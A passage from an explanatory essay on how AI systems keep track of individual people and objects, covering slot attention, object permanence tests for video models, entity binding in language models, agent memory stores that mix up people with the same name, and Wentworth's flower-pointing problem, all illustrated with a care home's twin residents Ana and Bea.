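Asking is also better than doing nothing whenever $p$ is above 0.1. With these values, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 98% sure that she is Ana or at least 90% sure that she isn't. For a glass of water, where the loss from a mix-up might be 1 instead of 50, it should not ask at 90% confidence.

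If the nurse is wrong 5% of the time, whichever twin it is, asking her is still worth 7.3. Asking is better than giving the medicine immediately as long as she is right more than about 71% of the time and her errors are independent of the assistant's.

If the probability used in this calculation is wrong, it can lead to the wrong choice. In the earlier calculation, a tracker's labels were right only 55% of the time after the twins had met ten times. At 55%, giving the medicine is worth −17 and asking is worth 4.5, so the assistant should ask. But if its tracker still reports 99%, it will hand over the pills without asking.

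Real tasks involve a series of such choices. Researchers model them as *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs, in which an agent sees only part of the state and some actions are useful mainly for what they reveal. Srivastava, Russell and colleagues extended BLOG to these problems in *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (2014). They had to specify what an agent can observe and act on when it doesn't know which objects exist. Their planner can handle cases that earlier ones could not represent, such as seeing a new object and picking it up.

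Recent robot planners use language models or vision-language models to generate hypotheses about what might be true. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate what a robot is uncertain about, so that it can take that uncertainty into account when planning. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) describes a planner for household robots that considers hypotheses about where hidden objects are and where the user wants things to go. The planner assigns a penalty of 5 for handling an object or opening a cupboard, up to 27 for moving around, depending on the distance, and 100 for attempting something impossible. The robot has to decide whether looking in another cupboard is worth the trip, much as the assistant has to decide whether to go and find a nurse.

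## Objects in AI models learned from video

In the urn model, the modeller states in advance that there are balls and that each has a colour. A neural network that learns from video starts with pixels and has no built-in concept of a ball or a woman. Some researchers build a set of containers into the network and train it to represent one object in each. Others train a large network to predict video and let it learn whatever about objects helps with prediction.

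### How slot attention finds objects

The best-known containers are *slots*. A slot is a list of numbers that can describe any object, much like the object files that psychologists propose for human vision. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a way to fill slots from a still image:

1. An image network divides the picture into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, its features.
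2. Each slot starts with random numbers.
3. The network scores how well each patch matches each slot, and divides the patch among the slots accordingly.
4. Each slot averages the features of the patches, giving more weight to those it has a larger share of, and uses the result to update its own numbers.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually three times in all.

If $M_{ij}$ is the score for patch $i$ and slot $j$, the slot's share of the patch is

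$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}.$$

The shares of each patch add up to one, so a slot can get a larger share only if other slots get less. Researchers therefore say that slots compete. Suppose two slots have scores of 3 and 1 for a patch that shows Ana's sleeve. The first slot gets 88% of the patch. Its next update makes it more like Ana, so it will probably get more of her patches in the next round.

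During training, a decoder draws a picture from each slot, along with a mask for the part of the image that the slot covers, and combines the pictures. Training adjusts the whole network until the combined picture resembles the original image, without using any object labels. Each slot can hold only a little information, and one whole ball is probably easier to describe in that space than halves of two balls. On simple rendered scenes with up to six objects, the masks scored 98.8 for agreement with the real objects, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

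### Why slots are interchangeable

Every slot follows the same learned rules, and only the starting numbers differ. If $X$ stands for the patches, $S$ for the starting slots and $\pi$ for any reordering of the slots, Locatello and colleagues prove that

$$\text{SlotAttention}(X, \pi S) = \pi\,\text{SlotAttention}(X, S).$$

If slots 1 and 3 swap their starting numbers, they also swap their results. Ana may be in slot 3 on one run and slot 5 on the next. A goal about "whoever is in slot 3" therefore has the same defect as a goal about "object 1" in a BLOG model.

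*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021) extended the method to video. After each frame, a predictor estimates what each slot should contain next, and the model starts the next frame from these estimates instead of random numbers. While Ana is in view, her slot begins each frame with a good description of her and gets most of her patches again. A user can also put an object in a chosen slot by giving the model a hint about it at the start. But after the first frame, only the slot's contents link it to Ana.

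Those contents are at risk as soon as she walks behind a pillar. In step 4, the weight of each patch in a slot's average is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_n a_{nj}},$$

so the weights always add up to one, however small the slot's shares are. Suppose Ana's slot now gets 2% of each of ten patches that show Bea, and nothing anywhere else. Each of those patches has a weight of $0.02/0.2$, or 10%, exactly as if the slot had won all ten outright. The slot gradually turns into a description of Bea. When Ana comes back, it no longer matches her, and another slot may take her patches.

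In *TSA*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) show a model losing track of a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot drifts onto the hull, and a different slot represents the kayaker afterwards. The opposite error can occur when an object enters the scene. *Object-Centric Temporal Consistency via Conditional Autoregressive Inductive Biases* (2024) describes how several empty slots may compete for the new object and all end up representing it, so that one woman is treated as two people.

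### Keeping a slot while its object is out of sight

The obvious remedy is to stop updating a slot when its object disappears. Nguyen and colleagues have the network learn an activation score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each slot in each frame. If $\tilde s_t$ is the update that slot attention proposes, the new slot is

$$s_t = \alpha\,\tilde s_t + (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}.$$

A score near zero leaves the slot unchanged and keeps the decoder from using it to help draw other things. On OVIS, a set of real videos in which objects often hide one another, a model that does this reached a HOTA tracking score of 36.2, compared with 8.1 for the best earlier slot model. Its HOTA score still fell the longer objects were out of sight, from 36.6 for objects that never disappeared to 23.7 for those gone for more than 20 frames.

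*iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) measures re-identification more directly, by testing whether an object that reappears returns to the slot it was in before. The model compares the share of the picture currently assigned to a slot with the largest share the slot has had so far. When the current share falls too far below that maximum around the object's last position, the model freezes the slot's description of the object's appearance but keeps updating its estimate of the object's position. It learns to do this from where objects reappear, without labels.

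In the rendered test videos, cones cover an object and sometimes carry it away. The table shows how often the object returned to its own slot when the camera was still. SlotContrast is an earlier slot model, and RAM is a tracker trained on labelled positions and identities.

| Time out of sight | SlotContrast | iSEE | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.0 s | 63% | 95% | 90% |
| 1.0 to 2.1 s | 27% | 86% | 96% |
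| 2.1 to 4.2 s | 20% | 92% | 86% |
| More than 4.2 s | 24% | 78% | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from the freezing step. Adding only that step to SlotContrast raised its overall rate from 32% to 78%, and the complete model reached 86%. But on real driving videos, iSEE returned cars to their own slots 48% of the time, compared with 87% for RAM. Paudel and colleagues also report that a slot can switch to a similar-looking object while its own is hidden. The model recognises objects mainly by appearance and expected position, so it would have trouble telling Ana and Bea apart if they went behind the same pillar.

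A related design, *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026), gives each slot a separate memory for identity. In a small test on 53 rendered clips in which an object vanished completely and returned, it scored 70.1 for grouping the objects correctly over time, a modest gain over the 65.0 scored by the better of two earlier models.

### Adding objects, or having none

Someone has to choose the number of slots in a slot model. Paudel and colleagues used 11 for the rendered scenes and 15 for the driving videos. *AXIOM* (2025) avoids this choice by using mixture models, which treat each observation as coming from one of several sources and can add a source when the existing ones are not enough. Its agent learns simple games from raw pixels within 10,000 steps, without a neural network and with far fewer parameters than standard models.

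A model that grows in this way doesn't need a spare slot for a new resident, but it can still represent one person as two. If Ana comes back from the hairdresser looking different, the model may add her as a new resident.

Other models have no entries for objects. Meta's V-JEPA models learn by filling in missing parts of videos. An encoder turns the visible patches into features, and a predictor estimates the features of the hidden ones. Any information about a ball is spread over the features of the patches around it. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a user can move through. Google DeepMind (2024) said that Genie 2 could remember out-of-view parts of a world and keep the world consistent for up to a minute. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the current version uses Gemini models to help keep the simulation coherent. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk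 through* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Google still acknowledges that objects can drift over time. Google's descriptions don't include how often a particular object comes back unchanged.

### Tests of surprise

Researchers have adapted the infant experiments to test such models. *IntPhys* (2018) tests them with pairs of simple videos, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that goes behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. A predictive model passes if its prediction error, which stands in for surprise, is higher for the impossible video. The first V-JEPA later got 98.3% of pairs right. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) therefore argues that general training on video is enough to teach a network that objects persist.

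*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,416 videos of realistic scenes. It covers four principles, which are that objects continue to exist, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. Each scene has two possible and two impossible videos, which combine the same events in different ways so that a model can't succeed by spotting an odd-looking frame. In some scenes the camera turns away and back. Three people rated each video for plausibility, and the majority rating counted as the human answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 50%.

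| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not reported | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most models and reported the best result on the main set, so poor settings don't explain the gap to human performance. But a model can fail a surprise test while still tracking the object, or pass one for the wrong reasons.

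### How long a hidden object lasts

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined V-JEPA 2's predictions directly. They rendered scenes in which a ball moves along a row, hid the strip it was moving through, and had the model predict the hidden strip's features. They then compared this prediction with the features of two complete versions of the scene, one in which the ball kept moving and one in which it vanished. If the prediction was closer to the version with the ball, they counted the model as expecting the ball to keep moving.

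The middle-sized version of V-JEPA 2 predicted the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment it disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The smaller version also fell to 0%, and the larger one to 17%. A trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to change the result of the comparison. The models did somewhat better with a ball that had stopped moving, predicting it in 13 to 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last view would have scored 97 or 98%. When a box closed over the ball and carried it off, the middle-sized model predicted the ball in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after a second and a half.

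These figures depend partly on the set-up. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as Meta does in training, the middle-sized model kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. They did not test the newer V-JEPA 2.1.

The predictor had access to this information, since a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's features whether a closed box contained a ball, with at least 91% accuracy throughout the 3.5-second test. Training the predictor for just 3,000 more steps on rendered boxes made it predict the ball in every scene for up to 2.9 seconds, without making it predict one in boxes that had never held one. But when a clip's last frames showed that a hidden ball had gone, the retrained model mostly kept predicting the ball for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap, whereas a model trained on natural video revised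 its prediction.

The same training raised the model's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, but so did similar training without any boxes. Even training on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7%. A better score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks hidden objects.

Nvidia's Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of a video from the previous ones, kept track of a ball in a stationary box for more than two seconds but lost track of it when the box moved. That failure is worrying if a robot needs to remember which drawer of a moving trolley holds Ana's pills.

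### Does the same object come back?

A model could pass most of these tests even if it replaced every hidden ball with an exact duplicate. Video generators offer another way to study the object that reappears, because they produce images of it.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 video generators on events that continue while the camera points elsewhere. In one, a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera turns back. Of 9,600 videos, only 2,073 showed something leave the frame and return clearly enough to judge. Some models kept the cat in view, so few of their videos could be judged. Kling 2.6 produced a usable return in 3.3% of its videos, while Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, did so in 73%.

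When objects did return, they tended to be in the same state as when they were last in view. A language model that accepts video input scored the returning objects from 0 to 1, and Lu and colleagues checked its scores against human judgments. The three generators with the highest rates of returning objects scored between 0.62 and 0.66 for showing them in the correct state. Events that changed an object in place, such as folding or tipping over, were harder than events that moved it. Gen3C scored 0.56 on changes in place and 0.71 on movements, probably because its record shows only how things were earlier.

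*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that tests identity more strictly. Two marked boxes close over different objects, trade places and open again, and the model has to draw each object in its own box. A model that remembers only positions will draw each object in the wrong box. The task is one of 150, of which 90 are about permanence and 60 about solidity. Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.5 million examples of these tasks. Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other models without knowing which model had made each video. It ranked first among the four models that continue a given video and third overall. The ranking shows that such training helps a model compete, but it doesn't measure how often the model draws the correct object in each box.

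### Are explicit objects necessary?

Supporters of general training can cite V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the original IntPhys, which it achieved without slots. Xie and Alanwar's experiments are stronger evidence because they show that a network without slots can learn to keep representing a hidden object. Continuing V-JEPA 2's usual training on other natural videos was enough to make a small version keep representing a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Slot models also owe much of their success to general training. The models of Nguyen and colleagues and of Paudel and colleagues both take their image features from DINOv2, a large network without slots.

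There is less evidence that making models larger will by itself solve the problem. The largest V-JEPA 2 model lost track of the moving ball almost as quickly as the smallest. Lu and colleagues found that enlarging the Wan generator from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score for the state of returning objects from 0.66 to 0.62. That difference is small, and fewer than a fifth of the videos from either version could be judged. Much larger models might still behave differently.

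But slots alone don't solve the problem either, since SlotContrast has them and loses most objects within about a second. In both approaches, the improvements came from protecting or training the memory of things out of sight. This fits Nayebi's result that an agent need not keep distinctions that its goals don't depend on. Ordinary video prediction may seldom penalise a model for forgetting what is in a closed box.

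Slots have a practical advantage for goals about individuals. If a slot reliably keeps representing Ana, a designer can attach the goal to it and check what it contains. In a model like V-JEPA 2, the designer would first have to train a separate program to find Ana in the model's features, and that program could pick out Bea by mistake.

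## People and things in language models and AI agents

A language model also starts without a separate place to store information about each individual. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*, partly from the activations of earlier tokens. If a model can answer questions about the sentence "Ana is in room 4 and Bea is in room 5", its activations must record which name goes with which room. Researchers call this link *binding*.

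### Objects in boxes

In 2023 it was still unclear whether language models could keep such links up to date as things changed. In a 2021 experiment, researchers had read the contents of beakers from a model's activations with about 75% accuracy. But in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) found that nearly 88% of the experiment's cases were trivial, because the beaker either had not changed or was empty at the end, and that accuracy on the rest was 3%.

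Kim and Schuster's test has seven boxes. The model reads a description of what each box holds, then up to 12 sentences describing objects being put in, taken out or moved between boxes. It then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". GPT-3 mostly repeated the box's original contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box. After seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 still listed the contents exactly in more than a quarter of cases. Kim and Schuster suggest that its training on code as well as text helped, because code has variables to keep track of.

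One version of the test resembles the problem of Ana and Bea. It includes a big brain and a small brain, and the text drops the adjective whenever a box holds only one of them. A reader who has lost track of Box 1 can't tell which brain "the brain in Box 1" is. GPT-3.5's performance on this version fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of changes grew.

### How well models do now

Later models are much better at following a changing situation. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could do this, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Models from the previous generation started well but often failed after a certain number of steps.

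*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared models with 48 people on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. People named the right final location for 87% of the simplest stories, but only 65% of those with three objects and three places. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were nearly always right, even with four objects. When the test only compared the probabilities a model gave to a right and a wrong ending, a model with 410 million parameters matched people. The people had 40 seconds to read each story and presumably couldn't look back at it afterwards, whereas a model can. Still, both large models date from 2024, so following a few named objects through a short story should no longer be difficult for a leading system.

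Long series of changes may still be harder for models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as a situation changed more times. Models did better when the test skipped the early changes and started from the more complicated situation they produced, so complexity alone doesn't explain the decline. Drożdż and Heilbron attribute people's errors to complexity, but their more complex stories also contain more moves, so people and models may differ less than they seem to.

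### Tags that link a name to a fact

Researchers have found out how models do this by changing activations and seeing how the answers change. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the LLaMA model texts that place, say, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and a matching tag to the country that goes with it. If $f_E(e)$ represents the name and $f_A(a)$ the country, the activations for pair number $k$ are

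$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad\text{and}\quad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags without changing the countries. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

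| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| The same changes with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing, because making two changes would not have restored the right answers if the changes had simply damaged the model.

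The tags contain nothing about Alice or Bob. Tags from a task about coloured shapes also worked fairly well for people and countries, giving 71% accuracy with three pairs, compared with 31% for random vectors. A binding tag therefore marks a thing without describing it, rather like one of Pylyshyn's visual indexes. The tags also have to be far enough apart. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two people nearly the same tag, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing.

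### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole route from question to answer in Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer as follows:

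1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks back for the drink that carries their marks, and retrieves that drink's own mark, "second drink".
4. It looks back again, to the second drink, and copies the word "coffee".

To test the last step, they ran the model on another story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the activations of the final token from this story into the original one, a layer at a time. When they copied a layer after 56, the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activations represented the drink itself. When they copied a layer from 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At that depth, the activations evidently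 represented only "first drink", which in the original story was beer.

The model uses a further link if the text says that Carla can see Bob. Otherwise, the right answer to "What does Carla believe is in Bob's bottle?" is "unknown". The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink when researchers copied in the activations of the sentence saying she can see him, taken from another story, at any layer from 10 to 23.

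These experiments used only two-character stories that the model had answered correctly, so they show more about how it succeeds than about why it fails.

### Why order of mention is not enough

Marking people as first or second works well when there are only two. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of texts that show which kind of information a model is using. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what she loves. They copied the final token's activations from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer.

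| What the copied activations contain | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| A position, "second in the list" | Jam |
| A name, "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer, "pie" | Pie |

With 20 entries, position determined nearly all the answers at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20% in the middle, where the models relied more on names and pointers. Many of the remaining answers there came from entries close to the right position. Models need pointers because they read in one direction. At the word "Tim", a model hasn't yet reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" there for a later question about who loves it.

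Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the combination with a score for each entry $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the position, the name and the pointer indicate, and each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights for names and pointers also vary along the list. The name and the pointer each favour exactly one entry, but position spreads its support in a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ is greatest around the middle of the list. An adjacent entry gets $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$ times as much positional support as the right one, which is 14% if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 88% if $\sigma$ is 2. If Ana is ninth on a list of 20 residents and Bea is tenth, a model using position alone could easily give Bea's dose when asked for Ana's.

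The formula's probabilities for each answer matched those of a Gemma 2 model with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the entries as equally likely. Adding 10,000 tokens of filler text between the entries almost eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, apart from the very first entry, and also weakened the signal from names.

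All the names in these lists were different. If a second resident called Ana moved in, the name would match two entries, and the model might have to fall back on position where position is least reliable.

### Two pills with one name

There is direct evidence of this sort of confusion for objects. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to the boxes to test whether models keep a running record of what is where. They trained simple classifiers to read this record from the activations at the end of the text. For CodeLlama 13B, the classifiers located fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects among all the boxes, compared with about 12% for guessing. But they were nearly 90% accurate about whether an object was in the box named in the question, compared with 50% for guessing. The model apparently works out the answer only after the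 question appears.

This works poorly for removals. When the text says "Remove the pill from Box 0", the model attaches a "removed" mark to the word "pill", and the mark suppresses "pill" as an answer for every box. The original test could not reveal this, because no two objects in it had the same name. Tang and colleagues wrote new texts in which the shortcut should fail:

| What the text says | Error | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
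|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | No pill in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The only hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0 | No hat in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Someone removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | No peach in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from the word "pill" brought the missing pill back in nearly three quarters of the failures in the first row, which is good evidence that the mark causes the error. An assistant that makes the same error might read that one Ana has gone home and stop mentioning the other Ana, although nobody has tested this with people. The models had to answer immediately. Tang and colleagues think written reasoning helps because it breaks the text into shorter stretches, so newer models that reason before answering may make fewer of these mistakes.

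Matching names more accurately can't separate people who share a name, like the two authors called David Lowe. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on people from the Mongol world, including five pairs of different people with the same name. Every model got all five pairs wrong when given only the names. With evidence about dates, family and politics, the models separated the pairs in every case but one, in which a model gave no decision.

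### How agents keep records of people

Binding tags last only as long as the text in front of the model. An agent that works with the same people for weeks therefore writes notes to a store outside the model and adds some of them to the prompt in later conversations. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, describe three steps:

1. *Summarise.* The system shortens the conversation. Mem0, a widely used memory system, has a language model extract brief facts, while StructMem extracts people, things and the relations between them.
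2. *Store.* The system combines the new notes with the old ones. Mem0's language model decides whether to add, update or delete a fact. StructMem adds to a network with a node for each person or thing.
3. *Retrieve.* Most systems turn the new request into a list of numbers and fetch the notes whose numbers are most similar. StructMem fetches the part of the network around whoever the request mentions.

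A system can confuse two people at any step. A summary may leave out a surname, the store may put two people named Ana on one node, and a search for "Ana's tablets" may find notes about both. Deciding which records belong on the same node is a form of record linkage, but these systems usually don't estimate the probability that two records concern the same person.

Garg and colleagues tested for confusion between people by storing a description of one person and asking about another. For example, they stored that Yuki Tanaka avoids shellfish and asked whether Noah Brooks eats it. All four systems did well, but when they retrieved more notes, the model sometimes replied that it had no memory of the person and then answered from somebody else's habits. The benchmark probably misses some storage errors, because its grader counts a fact as stored even if the system has attached it to the wrong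 person.

The notes can also be wrong from the start. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) had agents track who had paid for what in a group. The agents left out payments, recorded some twice and invented others. One agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recorded a payment for a sandwich that nobody had mentioned.

### Facts about the wrong person

In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) checked what a memory system puts in the prompt before the model answers. Their system gives each changeable fact a key, such as "Ana, time of evening pill". A new fact with the same key replaces the old one, which the system keeps as history. With correct keys, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated fact. When the system ignored the keys, 70.3% did.

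If the system gives an update a different key from the original, both versions stay active, and if it gives a fact someone else's key, it silently retires a correct one. Deng and Sinchaisri introduced such errors on purpose. When they gave 20% of updates a new key, 37% of prompts contained outdated facts. When they gave 20% the key of another fact, 22.5% of requests lost the current fact. Language models that assigned the keys missed few updates but filed some facts under the wrong heading, such as a room under a meeting. They always chose the right person, so in this test the merging step mixed up facts about one person but not the people themselves.

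Retrieval mixed up people who share a first name. The table shows how often the prompt contained a fact about the wrong person. The first test used artificial messages, and the second used ten conversations from LoCoMo, a public benchmark, with questions about speakers who share a first name.

| Rule for choosing the person | Artificial messages | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 54.3% |
| Identity score | 3.2% | Not applicable |
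| Only people in the conversation | 0% | 30.1% |

The 12.1% error rate understates the problem, because most requests used a name that only one person had. All 145 errors occurred among the 223 requests with an ambiguous name, a rate of 65%. In 94 of those errors, the right person's fact came first and the other person's appeared further down.

Limiting the search to people in the conversation removes these errors from the first test, but it finds only 2% of facts about anyone else. A nurse who asked about Ana would usually get nothing. The identity score is more flexible. It gives each candidate $e$

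$$\psi(e) = c(e) + g(e) + 0.25 \times 2^{-d(e)/30},$$

where $c(e)$ is 1 if the candidate is in the conversation and 0 otherwise, $g(e)$ is the share of the speaker's recorded connections that lead to the candidate, and $d(e)$ is the number of days since the system last observed a fact about her. The system then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(e) = \frac{e^{\psi(e)/0.5}}{\sum_{e'} e^{\psi(e')/0.5}}.$$

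Suppose the home now has an Ana Costa and an Ana Silva, and a nurse asks when Ana sees the physiotherapist. Ana Costa accounts for 30% of the nurse's connections but last came up 30 days ago, while Ana Silva accounts for 10% and came up today. Their scores are 0.425 and 0.35, which gives Ana Costa a probability of 54%. The system keeps Ana Costa's facts in the prompt and drops Ana Silva's. It also measures how uncertain it is, but doesn't pass that measure to the model that answers the nurse.

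In LoCoMo, the score couldn't help because the store had a single entry, "john", for two different men. Once a system has merged two people into one entry, it has no candidates to compare.

Models don't always repeat a wrong fact from the prompt. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test of two small models, 154 prompts contained an outdated fact. The larger model repeated it in 45 cases and the smaller in 67. Stronger models might ignore more outdated facts, but an appointment that belongs to another Ana looks just as current as the right one.

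### When the store has no answer

The study's most worrying result comes from 60 requests for a fact that was missing from the store, which held the same kind of fact about another person with the same name. Without a separate check for missing answers, every method returned the other person's fact every time. A check that looked for the exact kind of fact requested caught all 60 but relied on a fixed list of six kinds, and a check without such a list caught none.

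Agents that act on what they find have the same weakness. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, four of six methods for choosing a target acted on the wrong one in 20% of runs when names collided, and the other two never did. The paper also includes tasks in which it is unclear whom or what the user means, so the agent should ask. Three of the methods acted without asking in every run of these tasks, and a fourth did so in 92%.

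One remedy is to delay deciding who is who. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that preserves the information it receives and identifies the person or company in question only when someone asks. Multiple hypothesis tracking also delays such decisions. On 310 questions about a sales agent's artificial records, DISCERN scored 0.80 for identifying the right person or company, while none of eight other systems scored above 0.40. It was also the best at declining to answer when the evidence was insufficient. Language models graded the answers, and real records may be messier, but the gap is large. The older systems recalled facts about as well as DISCERN's simplest competitor, so they mainly struggled to identify which person or company the facts concerned.

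## Defining one object inside a more detailed model

An agent's memory store has an entry for Ana, even if some of the facts in it are about somebody else. A detailed physical model of the care home would have no entry for her. It would include the molecules that make up Ana at any given moment, but nothing would mark which ones they are. To attach a goal about Ana to such a model, a designer has to define her in terms of the model's parts, and that definition must still pick her out after she has moved, eaten and aged.

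### The flower problem

In *Pointing to a Flower* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth poses this problem for a simpler living thing. Imagine a simulation that tracks every molecule in a garden. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start and gives no further help. The task is to write code that can, at any later time, draw a box around that flower, produce a picture of it without the background, or list the particles inside it. The code must still work if the flower moves, grows, replaces most of its molecules or stands near others that look like it. If the flower has rotted away, the code may return an error.

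Wentworth goes through the simple answers and finds a case that defeats each one:

| What the code follows | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | Most of them leave the flower and others replace them |
| The place where the boundary was | The flower moves |
| Whatever looks like the original flower | The flower blooms or wilts, or another flower looks the same |
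| A recurring pattern in the data | There may be no other flowers |
| A dense region connected to the original one through space and time | Someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water |
| Cells with the same DNA, and whatever is within a few microns of them | A microscopy technique swells the flower and bursts its cells, but it is still the same flower |

Some of these rules resemble ones that fail in the care home. Tracking an object by its location is like looking after whoever lives in room 4, and tracking it by its appearance fails when Bea walks in. The DNA rule would fail there too, since identical twins have almost the same DNA. Wentworth makes the same point about cloned plants, and adds that the rule doesn't work for things without DNA.

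### A boundary that keeps the details inside

Wentworth's own answer depends on how much information about the flower reaches the rest of the garden. Its outer shape and colour affect things at a distance by altering air currents, deflecting raindrops and forming an image in an onlooker's eye. The exact arrangement of its cells has almost no effect at a distance, because the random motion of the surrounding molecules wipes out that sort of detail before it gets far.

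To make this precise, let $X$ be the variables inside a boundary and $Y$ the variables far away from it, with a noisy region in between. A summary $f(X)$ is sufficient if the rest of $X$ adds nothing to predictions about $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

The boundary marks out a region of space at every moment. The user has fixed the first region, and the code must choose the later ones. Wentworth proposes choosing them so that the summary needs less information than it would for any slightly different boundary.

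Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe a flower's outer shape and colour, and 1,000 bits to describe the layout of its veins. If the boundary follows the flower, the summary needs about 50 bits. If someone moves the flower and the boundary stays behind, the flower becomes one of the far-away things to predict. Its veins are still arranged as they were when it was inside, so the summary has to include them too, for a total of about 1,050 bits.

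The same reasoning applies to the cases in the table. New molecules take up places in the old structure, and blooming leaves much of that structure unchanged. Water destroys at least as much fine detail as air does. The microscopy technique preserves the layout of the cells, which is why biologists find it useful.

The rule also gives the right answer for the twins. If they pass behind a hedge, a boundary could surround Ana before the hedge and Bea after it. That boundary would leave out Ana's bones, scars and memories, so the summary would have to describe these, even if nobody could tell the two women apart by looking.

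The rule defines which woman is Ana, but it doesn't tell an assistant with a corridor camera how to recognise her. Wentworth argues that an observer can use the definition without knowing the details it relies on. Someone who passes a flower every day expects its veins to be arranged as they were yesterday, without ever having examined them. Similarly, the assistant would need to model each woman as having some lasting internal structure, but it wouldn't need to know what that structure is.

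### Objections and replies

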